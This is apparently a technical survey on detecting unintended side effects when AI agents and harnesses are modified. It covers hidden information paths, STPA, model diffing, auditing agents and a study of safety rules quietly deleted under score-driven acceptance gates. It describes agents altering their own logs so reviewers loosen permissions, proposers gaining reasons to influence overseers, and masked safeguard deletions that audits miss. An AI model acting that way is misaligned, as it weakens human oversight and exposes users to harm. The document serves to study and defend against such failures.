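Suppose the reviewer stops requiring approval for any command that hasn't failed for a month. The agent's delete commands used to fail one time in ten because the agent got the folder name wrong. After the edit, the logs show no failures, so the reviewer lets the agent delete folders without approval. One day the agent uses a wrong name that belongs to a real folder, and deletes that folder.

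The score the gate used couldn't have reflected this. The grader's entry for logs is also a 2, so the logs can affect a score only after the reviewer or the next proposer has acted on them. By then the gate has already accepted the edit.

The company can deal with the path in several ways. It can measure the effect by having a separate program count failed commands, and reject any child whose logs don't match the count. It can close the path by moving the logging into code that the agent cannot edit. Or it can leave the path open but limit the damage, for example by letting the agent delete at most 20 files a day, all from folders with backups. Accepting the path as it stands would be hard to justify, but a change in the style of the notes that other users read is probably acceptable.

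Pu and colleagues describe the Hyperagents experiment, which followed a real path of this kind from the planted tasks, through the process that revises the agent, to later versions of the agent. A path can do harm even if all the information at its start was accurate, because information can change along the way. Gong and colleagues note that when an agent turns a successful strategy into a reusable skill, it may leave out the conditions that made the strategy safe.

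### What carries over to AI changes

The table and the rule for indirect paths apply almost unchanged to a system that modifies itself, but the rule is less selective there. In the example, 15 of the 36 cells contain direct reads and indirect paths add another 16, so 31 cells contain a dependency. Nearly everything is connected to everything else because the proposer reads the results of earlier changes and writes the next one. It makes sense to check the shortest paths first, along with those that end at a permission or a safeguard.

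Many of the paths will be false alarms, so someone has to read the code to tell which are real. Gligor reports that an automated analysis of one secure operating system flagged 68 suspicious flows, of which 14 led to covert channels. Another tool flagged 117 in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false.

Capacity in bits is a less suitable measure for omitted effects than for covert channels. The damage from a covert channel grows with the amount of data that a cooperating sender and receiver pass. An omitted effect needs no sender, and even a one-bit change, such as switching off a permission check, can cause a large loss. For most channels, a limit on the possible loss, such as the 20 files a day, is therefore more useful than a limit on information.

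Bits are still the right unit for what the proposer can learn about hidden tests. If the proposer sees only whether the gate accepted each child, it learns at most 1 bit per round, or 80 bits in 80 rounds. If it sees how many of 40 tests the child passed, the limit rises to $\log_2 41 \approx 5.4$ bits per round, or about 430 bits in all. If it sees the result of every test, the limit is 40 bits per round.

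Kemmerer could also assume a fixed set of operations, but an edit to an AI system may add a tool that reads or writes something new. The company therefore has to update the table whenever a child gains a tool, a file or a connection. A security policy states which flows of information it forbids, but most AI systems have no such document, so somebody has to decide which effects matter.

### Which variables the score gives reason to affect

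The table shows that an edit can reach the permissions, but not whether selecting edits by score will favour those that do. A causal influence diagram can help show this. It is a graph with nodes for a decision, the utility and each other variable that matters. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another.

Everitt, Carey and others proved in 2021 that, in a graph with one decision, an objective can give a reason to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to the variable and on to the utility. Such a path makes a reason possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the effects along the path may be too small or may cancel out.

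In the example, the decision is which edit to make and the utility is the child's score. Two of the paths are

$$\text{edit} \to \text{log entries} \to \text{running time} \to \text{score}$$

$$\text{edit} \to \text{log entries} \to \text{permissions} \to \text{deleted files}.$$

The log entries affect the score, so a proposer trying to raise it has a reason to shorten them. The permissions and the deleted files don't affect the score, because the grader has finished before the reviewer acts. They change only as a side effect, so the proposer has no reason to seek looser permissions. Protecting the log entries would be enough to stop this particular loss.

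The answer changes if the utility covers a longer period, even though the table would be the same. Suppose the proposer maximises the total score over the next year, as a Gödel machine maximises its total future reward. Looser permissions may let later children finish more tests, which adds a path from permissions to the utility. The same edit then has a second benefit, and the proposer has a reason to look for other ways to influence the reviewer.

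A diagram like this takes little effort to draw, and most of that effort goes into agreeing on the arrows. It doesn't help find missing variables, because it contains only variables somebody already thought of. The theorem also describes a decision-maker that chooses the best option. A proposer that suggests edits almost at random, followed by a gate, will come closer to that in a long run with many candidates than in a short one.

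### Actions that are missing, late or kept up too long

Engineers developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for industries such as aviation, where accidents often happen even though every component works as designed. Mylius (2025) describes four stages in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. The analyst first lists the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards, or dangerous states of the system, that could lead to them. The analyst then diagrams who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. The third stage is to identify how each control action could be unsafe, and the fourth is to work out what could cause this.

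An action can be unsafe in four ways. Applied to the reviewer's decision to let the agent run a command without approval, they suggest these questions:

| How the action could be unsafe | In the example |
|---|---|
| Somebody fails to take it | The reviewer doesn't restore the approval requirement after the agent's code changes |
| Somebody takes it and causes a hazard | The reviewer lets the agent delete folders because the logs are incomplete |
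| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The reviewer loosens the permissions before the new child has run long enough to fail |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | A permission for one job stays in place after the job is done |

The write-read table pointed to the incomplete logs, but its marks show only that the reviewer can alter the permissions, not whether or when the reviewer does so.

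Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company. They based the company on public documents, so the findings illustrate the methods and are not evidence about any real developer. One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards no longer match the capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model. A gate can produce this hazard just by accepting a better child. The edit changes no safeguard, so it adds nothing to a write-read table, but a monitor designed for the parent now has to supervise a more capable agent.

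One related method looks for gaps in documents about how a system is supposed to work. Carlucci and colleagues found that companies' published safety frameworks and regulation name an authority that could widen a model's deployment, but none that could narrow it. They also found that these documents describe checks that judge each code change separately, but name nobody responsible for how the access rules drift over many changes. They point out that such people may exist without appearing in public documents.

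STPA can also produce rules that a program enforces. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague the reason, which reveals the appointment. Each tool worked correctly, but the agent leaked private information by putting details from the calendar in an email. Doshi and colleagues start from this loss of privacy and derive a rule that an email must not contain details private to anyone but its recipient. They want a program outside the agent to check every tool call against such rules. They searched all sequences of steps up to a fixed length in a formal model of the system, and found leaks without the rules and none with them. The guarantee holds only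 if someone correctly labels what is private.

STPA mostly takes skilled people's time. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects that would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents if they had been discovered earlier. Gligor reports that a manual search of the Secure Xenix source code for covert channels took two programmer-years. Neither figure comes from an AI system that changes every few minutes, and no team could repeat either effort for every edit. A realistic plan is to analyse the loop once in depth and then check each edit against that analysis.

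Language models could do some of this work, as Mylius suggests, but using them creates new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis and identifies hazards including an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. A learned controller is also harder to analyse than an engineered one. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that the usual STPA steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpretation for a trained neural network.

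### Why a list is complete only at one level

All of these methods start from a description of the system, so they miss any path that runs through something the description leaves out. In Kemmerer's own example, he first worked from an English description, then had to add a row for the results that some operations return when he turned to a formal specification. He also noted that in real code, the list of processes with a file open would have a maximum size. A process could then fill the list and cause an error that another process could detect, which would create another channel.

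Gligor compared a table based on the reference manuals with an automated analysis of the source code for three variables in Secure Xenix. The table missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. In another system, much of the code for auditing, debugging and monitoring performance had no counterpart in the formal specification, because the designers had considered it irrelevant to security. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake with logging code.

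Source code isn't the lowest level either, because it doesn't describe the hardware. A circuit diagram of Thompson's evolved chip would not have shown how some cells affected their neighbours. In the invented agent's table, nobody can write to the tests, but that row describes the design, and it is wrong if the folder with the tests happens to be writable.

Model weights can all go into one row of the table, but then the table can't distinguish training that teaches the model to flatter users from training that improves the code it writes. Distinguishing them would require separate rows for different behaviours, and somebody would have to think of those behaviours first.

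The choice of level also depends on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues kept their description coarse to make it manageable, and they expect other analysts to identify different hazards from the same documents. They think the methods open these judgements to inspection but don't remove them.

Leaving an item out of the table is a worse error than merging it with another. An analyst who merges two rows and keeps all their marks still has every real path in the table, along with some false ones, but one who omits a row loses the paths through it. A cautious analyst can therefore add a row for "anything else on the machine" and a column for "anyone else" so that no path is missing, but these additions don't identify what to measure or close.

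## Comparing the system before and after the change

One way to look for effects missing from a table of pathways is to run the parent and the child on the same inputs and compare what they do. The comparison has to be made input by input, because two systems with the same average can behave very differently on individual inputs.

### Equal averages and changed answers

Suppose the parent and the child each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. They may have answered the same 800, but the results could also look like this:

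| | Child right | Child wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parent right | 600 | 200 |
| Parent wrong | 200 | 0 |

The two systems get the same score, although the change corrected 200 answers and introduced 200 new errors. If the new errors all concern drug doses, a hospital that adopts the changed system has a serious problem that the score doesn't show.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) defines a flip as a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one, or the reverse. A change from one wrong answer to another doesn't count. Research on model updates also uses the term negative flip, for a question that the parent answers correctly and the child doesn't. The negative flip rate is the share of the questions the parent answered correctly that the child gets wrong. In the table, it is 200 out of 800, or 25 per cent.

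Counting flips requires questions with known answers. Divergence doesn't, because it compares the probabilities behind the answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If $P$ is the parent's distribution at some point in a text and $Q$ is the child's, two common measures are total variation and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

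$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |P(v) - Q(v)|, \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

Total variation and KL divergence are both zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the parent gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while the child gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The most likely answer is still "yes", so there is no flip, but the total variation is 0.2 and the KL divergence is about 0.12. If both models sample their answers from these distributions, the child will answer "no" three times as often as the parent.

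Dutta and colleagues studied compressed models, mainly ones that store each weight with fewer bits. Across six compression schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most about 2 per cent, but five of the schemes produced many flips, up to 13.6 per cent of answers. Models with many flips also did worse in open-ended conversations graded by GPT-4.

The gains and losses nearly cancelled, which is surprising because a question has more wrong answers than right ones. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to how far a model's first choice leads its second. When Llama2-70b answered correctly, that lead was usually large, so a small disturbance rarely changed the answer. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0 per cent of the model's correct answers and 13.2 per cent of its incorrect ones. With four options, at least a third or so of the changed wrong answers become right by luck. A small random disturbance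 therefore tends to leave the average stable, so a stable average is no evidence that the changed model behaves like the original.

Total variation is the easier of the two divergences to interpret. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models with the originals, and counted how often the most likely next token changed. That rate was typically about 1.05 times the total variation, so a total variation of 0.04 means that the most likely next token changes roughly 4 per cent of the time. Doubling a small disturbance roughly quadruples KL divergence, so a few strongly affected tokens can dominate its average. When Felicio compared pairs of compressed copies across different models and texts, KL divergence ranked the pair in the wrong order in 11 per cent of cases, and total variation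 in 1 per cent.

A compressed model is supposed to imitate the original, so every difference counts against it. But an edit that fixes a bug has to change some answers, so flips and divergence only show which cases to check. Someone still has to read those cases, starting with the negative flips.

### What ordinary updates change

Language models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, so some apparent flips are noise. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model 2,000 multiple-choice questions, repeating each question ten times. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. By Cacioli's criterion, Qwen 3 did better on 306 questions and worse on 254. It improved in economics, physics and psychology and got worse in law.

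The criterion was lenient because it counted any difference of two or more answers out of ten as a change. If both versions answered a question correctly half the time, chance alone would produce such a difference in about half of all comparisons. But half of the 560 changed questions shifted by at least nine of the ten answers, which chance can't explain. Cacioli also shuffled the version labels and found that the number of losses was no higher than shuffling could produce. Swapping the labels only turns gains into losses and vice versa, so this test doesn't establish whether the individual losses are real.

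A single run per question is a poor guide to what an update changed. For an update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, single runs missed 179 of the 425 questions that had changed over repeated runs, and 83 of the 329 questions they flagged hadn't reliably changed. These figures are approximate, because Cacioli's other counts for this update conflict. Someone comparing two systems should therefore run each input several times, and also compare two sets of runs of the parent to see how much difference to expect from noise.

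An easily computed signal that predicted negative flips would greatly reduce the checking needed. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for one in six updates of open models and found none that was best everywhere. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while measures of divergence helped more often on hard mathematics and code. On one multiple-choice benchmark, confidence separated negative flips from other answers well when the researchers already knew which questions the old model had answered correctly, but only slightly better than chance when they didn't.

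Sending the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to the old model clearly raised accuracy in only one of three cases, by 1.8 percentage points. It didn't help more often because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one had right.

### Open-ended audits by language models

Flips and divergence measure only how much the system changed. A language model can read the two systems' answers side by side and describe how they differ.

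Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, split the comparison into two steps. They sort prompts into groups by subject and have the original and changed models answer them. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from a group and writes a hypothesis about how they differ, such as that one model gives more cautious advice. Another language model then scores new answers, using the hypothesis to judge which model wrote each one. The hypothesis is kept only if these scores separate the two models better than chance would, after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested that aims to keep false alarms to 5 per cent of the reported differences on average.

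In a test of the method, one copy of a model was secretly instructed to adopt a persona. The test covered 36 personas, with four runs each. The method found the persona in every run, though on average only 65 per cent of the prompt groups revealed it. Other hypotheses passed the statistical test but described a vaguer, related trait, so a hypothesis that passes can be true without being the best description. The 5 per cent figure accounts only for chance and does not estimate how many real differences the prompts failed to bring out.

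Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an auditor that writes its own prompts. The auditor has up to ten turns, can request five answers to a prompt from each model, and starts from the assumption that the models are identical. Fifty runs on each pair of Gemini models produced findings that held up in spot checks:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines to refusals about weapons, even when nobody had mentioned self-harm, while Gemini 3 Pro did not.
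- Gemini 3 Flash reused the name "Elias Thorne" heavily in short stories.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied with unsafe requests that the older 2.0 version refused.

A gate should account for side effects like the last of these. A developer might not have thought to test for the first two.

The auditor rarely raised false alarms when the two models were identical, and the team expects to reduce the rate further. In other tests, the team gave one model a hidden rule that applied only under a certain condition, such as avoiding the letter "e" when the prompt contained quotation marks. The auditor was better at identifying the changed behavior than the condition that triggered it. Conditions that are rare in its starting prompts should be the hardest to find. In one such test, the model switched to British English when the prompt contained spelling errors, and the auditor reported an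 unrelated difference.

The auditor also failed to detect that a Gemma model had been trained to assume its user is a woman. It reported instead that the model gave shorter answers, used less formatting and no longer mentioned being an AI when discussing dangerous situations. The team confirmed several of these differences. Such findings are useful to someone who already knows what the training was for and wants to find its side effects.

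Larger tests need many models with known hidden behaviours. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 such models with 14 kinds of behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. Auditing agents did much better on models that had learned the behaviour from documents than on those trained on examples of it. Auditors may also miss a behaviour because the model doesn't show it clearly. When *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, only 7 showed their documented behaviour clearly enough to pass.

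### Comparing internals

Model diffing is the study of what changed between two models, and much of it compares their internals. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simple method. A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called its activations. The researchers ran a model and its fine-tuned copy on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. Adding a multiple of that difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data.

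One of their 33 test models had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the kind of transfer that Cloud and colleagues discovered. When the researchers added the difference, the model wrote a joke about a barista and a physicist that was full of cats. They didn't have to ask about cats, so the method can reveal a trait that nobody suspects. Across the test models, an auditing agent with access to such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models.

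The method may work less well on ordinary updates. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, and real training data is usually varied.

Another method uses a crosscoder, which learns a shared dictionary of features (recurring patterns in the activations) for two models. Features that only one model uses point to possible differences between them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders for this purpose in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extended the method to models with different designs in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and a mechanism for refusing copyrighted material in GPT-OSS-20B.

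It is hard to say which method raises the fewest false alarms, because the reported results can't be compared. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that one method is scored on how many triggered prompts it catches at a fixed false alarm rate, while another is scored on a grader's opinion of a written description.

If only the harness changes, the model's weights are identical, so comparing them reveals nothing. The useful comparison covers everything the two systems do, including the files they write, the commands they run and the permissions they request. Comparing only their answers would miss an edit that stops an agent from writing its logs.

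### SAHOO, an index of drift

A developer may want one number to watch over many rounds. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index that compares the current response to a task with the original one:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{semantic}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{lexical}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structural}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distributional}}.$$

The four parts of the index measure changes in meaning, vocabulary, format and the overall spread of recent responses. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights to people's judgements of which responses had drifted. The process stops if the index passes 0.44, if a response breaks all of its explicit constraints, or if the estimated risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high.

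They tested it with Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks, for up to 20 rounds each:

| | Quality before | Quality after | Mean index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |

The code and mathematics tasks broke no constraints, while the truthfulness tasks broke them 170 times, mostly through fabrication.

These results don't show that the safeguards prevented anything, because Sahoo and colleagues didn't run the same process without them. The model also made no lasting changes to itself. Each round gave it a new prompt with feedback on its last answer, and that feedback drew on a reference solution. The paper gives conflicting values for some basic figures, such as the share of tasks that converged (27.5 or 91.5 per cent) and the number of tasks used for calibration (6 or 18).

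The index also has omitted channels, because it depends only on the text of responses. Two children that write the same answers get the same value even if one has deleted its logs or gained new permissions. The index also doesn't measure harm. Changing a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams in a long answer would barely affect any of the four parts, while turning a correct paragraph into a list could affect several. If the original system already behaved badly, a low index would mean only that the changed system still does, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge. People could use the index to decide when to investigate, but a low value is weak evidence of safety.

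### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a child runs 300 times without causing harm. If each run independently has probability $p$ of causing harm, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 test runs show no harm, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of harm is about 1 per cent. A system that handles 10,000 tasks a day could therefore cause harm 100 times a day and still have a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without harm.

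The bound holds only if the audit catches every harmful run. If it catches half of them, 300 clean runs are consistent with a rate as high as 2 per cent. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks also provide less evidence than one run on each of 300 tasks, because runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Testing one child 300 times provides evidence about that child only, so estimating how often changes do harm would require testing many different changes.

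Such a sample of changes can also help estimate how much remains undiscovered. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the types that appear exactly once. If people examine $n$ changes, each shows at most one type of side effect, and $n_1$ types appear exactly once, then

$$\Pr(\text{the next change shows a new type}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n}.$$

With 200 changes and four types that appear once, the estimate is 4/200, or 2 per cent.

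If a type of side effect occurs in a share $p_i$ of changes, the chance that it is absent from the first $n$ changes and present in the next is $p_i(1-p_i)^n$. The chance that it appears exactly once among all $n+1$ changes is $n+1$ times as large, because the single appearance could come at any position. Adding these chances over all types, which doesn't require knowing how many types exist, shows that the chance that the next change shows a new type equals the expected number of types seen exactly once among $n+1$ changes, divided by $n+1$.

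With only four such types, the estimate is rough, and the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 5 per cent. The estimate also depends on how people define a type. Someone who treats "deletes the log" and "shortens the log" as separate types will count more types that appear only once and get a higher estimate. The estimate doesn't measure how bad an unseen type would be, so it can't justify accepting a 2 per cent risk.

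### When the sample differs from real use

Both calculations assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the sample. Selection by score breaks this assumption. Suppose people test changes from the base distribution, the changes the proposer would make if nothing were selected by score, and a share $p$ of them is harmful. If the gate accepts harmful changes $r$ times as often as others, their share among accepted changes is

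$$\frac{rp}{1 - p + rp}.$$

Suppose the gate accepts 5 per cent of harmless changes but every change that deletes a slow safety check, because the deletion saves time. Then $r = 20$, and if 1 per cent of proposals are harmful, about 17 per cent of accepted changes are. The 300 clean proposals that gave a bound of 1 per cent therefore provide much weaker assurance about the accepted changes.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) constructs an extreme case using a benchmark with a time limit. In a version with 20 tasks, the first agent solves them all, but too slowly to earn any points. Each accepted update makes one more task fast enough to count but reduces the number of tasks solved by one. After ten updates, the score has risen from 0 to 10 and the number of solved tasks has fallen from 20 to 10. Every accepted update is harmful, even if such updates are rare among those proposed.

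Sampling from the changes that the gate accepted can reduce this problem, but each accepted child may still lead the proposer to suggest new kinds of change. For example, an agent that gains a tool for sending email can have side effects that no earlier sample could contain, so a Good–Turing estimate from before that edit no longer applies.

Deployment can also differ from the test. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, had agents write programs for tasks in five domains, along with checks to report failures. The programs scored high, but when the environment changed, the checks missed at least half of the resulting failures in four of the five domains. A separate monitor based on records of normal runs caught most of the failures in three domains. The strongest agent wrote much better checks once the researchers told it that nothing else would alert it to a failure.

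Evaluators can run the parent and the child side by side on recent real tasks, with the child's actions confined to a copy of the system, and repeat the comparison when the tasks change. This brings the sample closer to actual use, but it still reveals only differences that appear during the comparison. If the child has lost one safeguard but another still blocks the harm, both systems behave alike, and finding the loss requires removing safeguards one at a time.

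## Testing for safeguards whose loss is hidden

Suppose an assistant has two rules against using other people's passwords, and either rule alone is enough to prevent it. If an edit deletes one of them, the edited assistant behaves just like the original and an audit finds nothing wrong, but one further failure could now lead to harm. In experiments from October 2026, So and colleagues measured how such edits, which they call masked deletions, build up under different acceptance gates.

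### Overlapping safeguards and margin

They tested agents in two simulated environments, each with four written safeguards against one kind of harm. In AppWorld, an agent writes code to use apps such as Gmail and Amazon on someone's behalf. Its notes contain login details, and in some tasks, the traps, the note for the app it needs holds another person's working password. A program flags any use of that person's login and any change to their account. The safeguards are:

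- owner labels, which begin each note with its owner's name;
- credential matching, a rule to use a noted password only if it matches the user's own;
- an account check after each login;
- a general rule against using other people's credentials.

In OpsSim, an agent clears old entries from a simulated computer service. In trap tasks, the notes include suggested commands that would also delete an entry still in use. The safeguards are instructions to stay within the scope of the request, ask the owner before deleting, limit the use of administrator rights and do a dry run before any broad deletion.

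So and colleagues measured harm under all 16 combinations of safeguards in each environment. Let $T$ be the set of safeguards that remain and $h(T)$ the share of trap tasks in which the agent does harm. They call $T$ protected if $h(T) \le \tau$, with $\tau = 0.05$. The margin is the smallest number of further safeguards whose loss would let harm through:

$$m(T) = \min\{\,|T \setminus T'| \;:\; T' \subseteq T,\; h(T') > \tau\,\}.$$

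These are some of the results for AppWorld with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the study's main model:

| Safeguards left | Harm rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 2 |
| Owner labels only | 0 | 1 |
| Credential matching only | 0.008 | 1 |
| Account check and general rule | 0.058 | 0 |
| General rule only | 0.167 | 0 |
| None | 0.692 | 0 |

A deletion is masked if the system is protected before and after it, and exposing if the system is protected only before it. Deleting the owner labels from the full set is masked because credential matching still works. Deleting credential matching as well raises the harm rate to 0.058, just over the limit, so the full set has a margin of 2. With a limit of 0.10, the margin would be 3.

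### Why a harm audit misses the deletion

Let $h_{01}$ be the chance that the child does harm on a trap task where the parent doesn't. After a masked deletion, $h_{01}$ can't exceed the child's own harm rate, which is at most $\tau$. An audit of $k$ independent trap tasks therefore notices the deletion with a probability of at most

$$1 - (1-\tau)^k = 1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.19 \quad\text{for } k = 4.$$

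Four trap tasks is a realistic audit size, because most of the loops used batches of 40 tasks and drew a tenth of them from the traps. In AppWorld, the measured value of $h_{01}$ was 0.016 for deletions that left the child protected and 0.422 for those that didn't. If trap tasks are independent, a four-task audit detects about 6 per cent of the deletions that left the child protected and about 89 per cent of the others.

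A larger audit would measure the child's harm rate more precisely, but a child below the limit would still pass. Deleting the safeguard changed how the child would behave if it lost another one, and running the child with its remaining safeguards intact doesn't measure that. A score that counts harm can therefore still omit a loss of safety margin.

So and colleagues checked this by applying a different score, success minus $\lambda$ times harm, to decisions they had already recorded. In AppWorld, raising $\lambda$ from zero to infinity cut the acceptance of exposing deletions from 42 to 17 per cent. Acceptance of masked deletions went from 57 to 56 per cent.

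### Noise and real gains

If a gate can't measure the loss of margin, its decision depends mostly on task success. Let $g$ be the deletion's true effect on the success rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the difference between child and parent on a single task. Over $n$ tasks the average difference has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the effect measured in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{g\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}.$$

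A greedy gate accepts any positive difference, so its probability of accepting a change is about $\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gate that applies a one-sided 5 per cent test requires a difference of at least 1.645 standard errors, so its probability of accepting a change is about $\Phi(z - 1.645)$.

When $z$ is near zero, noise determines whether a deletion is accepted. In this regime, which So and colleagues call "drift", a term from population genetics, a greedy gate accepts nearly half of such deletions, or fewer if the parent and child often tie. The significance test accepts about 5 per cent.

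When $z$ is large, the deletion truly raises task success, and they call this regime selection. For example, a rule to ask the owner before deleting a file takes up one of the agent's steps. Removing it might raise success by 10 percentage points. With $g = 0.10$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the approximation gives:

| Tasks in the batch | $z$ | Greedy gate accepts | 5% test accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 | 81% | 23% |
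| 40 | 1.26 | 90% | 35% |
| 120 | 2.19 | 99% | 71% |

Adding test data makes it easier for the gate to detect that the safeguard lowers the score, so the gate becomes more likely to accept a change that removes it. This happens even though people normally add test data to make a gate more reliable.

### What happened in the loops

So and colleagues ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules, usually for eight rounds each. In 393 of the loops, they planted a proposal in every round to delete one of the remaining safeguards, chosen at random. This let them compare gates under the same pressure, but it doesn't show how often a real proposer would suggest such edits.

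With DeepSeek, deleting a safeguard in AppWorld had almost no effect on task success, so those loops were in the drift regime. The greedy gate accepted 48 per cent of proposed deletions. Five of its six loops ended unprotected, and four of those had no safeguards left. The significance test accepted 4 per cent, and none of its six loops ended unprotected.

The audits gave no warning. Gates that used only success as their criterion accepted 32 deletions that left the child protected. The batches used for those decisions contained 114 trap tasks, and the child did not do harm that the parent avoided in any of them.

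The test reduces drift but doesn't stop it. If its acceptance rates stayed the same, the chance of an unprotected system would be 19 per cent after 64 rounds and 77 per cent after 200, according to a projection by So and colleagues. Sequential tests are meant to solve this problem. The test also blocks many useful changes. It accepted one real improvement of 7.5 percentage points in only 8 per cent of simulated decisions, compared with 96 per cent for the greedy gate.

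In OpsSim, selection favoured removing safeguards when the agent had only three steps per task. DeepSeek solved 30 per cent of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and all of them with none. Asking the owner was the only safeguard that was enough by itself with DeepSeek and two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The significance test still accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete it from a system that had all four safeguards.

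To vary the cost of that one safeguard, So and colleagues gave the agent a fourth step and made the owner fail to reply on some tasks. The table lists how many of six loops lost protection under the significance test:

| Success lost to the safeguard | 20-task batches | 40-task batches | 120-task batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | – | 0 | 5 |
| 8 points | – | 1 | 5 |
| 15 points | 0 | 6 | – |

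The test itself explains much of this. It counts only the tasks that one system solves and the other doesn't, and calculates how often coin flips would favour the child at least as strongly. If the child solves all of them, five such tasks are enough ($1/2^5 \approx 3\%$) and four aren't ($1/2^4 \approx 6\%$). Removing a safeguard that lowers the score by 15 points produces about three such tasks in a batch of 20 and about five in a batch of 40.

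The result for 120 tasks is weaker because those batches contained repeats from a pool of 60 ordinary tasks. Counting each distinct task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances. The comparison between 20 and 40 tasks doesn't have this problem.

A simulation made before the runs predicted that protection would break once a safeguard lowered the score by about 20, 9 and 3 points for the three batch sizes, respectively. So and colleagues also registered 177 predictions in advance, of which 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 couldn't be scored. Of the 14 tests behind their main claims, 7 held. Three of the others went in the predicted direction but fell short of the registered threshold, two showed a larger effect than expected, and two showed that a gate that audits harm protected less than expected. The main direction of the results seems sound, but the study is a poor basis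 for estimating exact rates in other settings.

### The same harness with a weaker model

Losing a safety margin causes harm only if something else fails later. To test one such failure, So and colleagues gave the finished AppWorld harnesses to Qwen3-30B, a weaker model. In one loop they describe, the gate rejected any child harness that did new harm on a trap task in the batch, but it accepted three deletions in a row, which left only credential matching. That loop's final harness misused credentials in 2.5 per cent of trap runs under DeepSeek and 57.5 per cent under Qwen3-30B.

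The gates compare as follows, with six AppWorld loops each:

| Gate | Loops that ended unprotected | Average final margin | Harm under Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Greedy, with about 4 trap tasks audited per batch | 1 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Greedy, with 120 harm runs per child | 0 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Greedy, with every single safeguard removed in turn | 0 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Significance test | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

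The large harm audit kept every system safe under the original model, but five of its six final systems had a margin of only 1. It did much better in a version of OpsSim where each trap had exactly one safeguard, rejecting all 23 deletions that the greedy rule would have accepted. Large harm audits are therefore a good defence when safeguards don't overlap.

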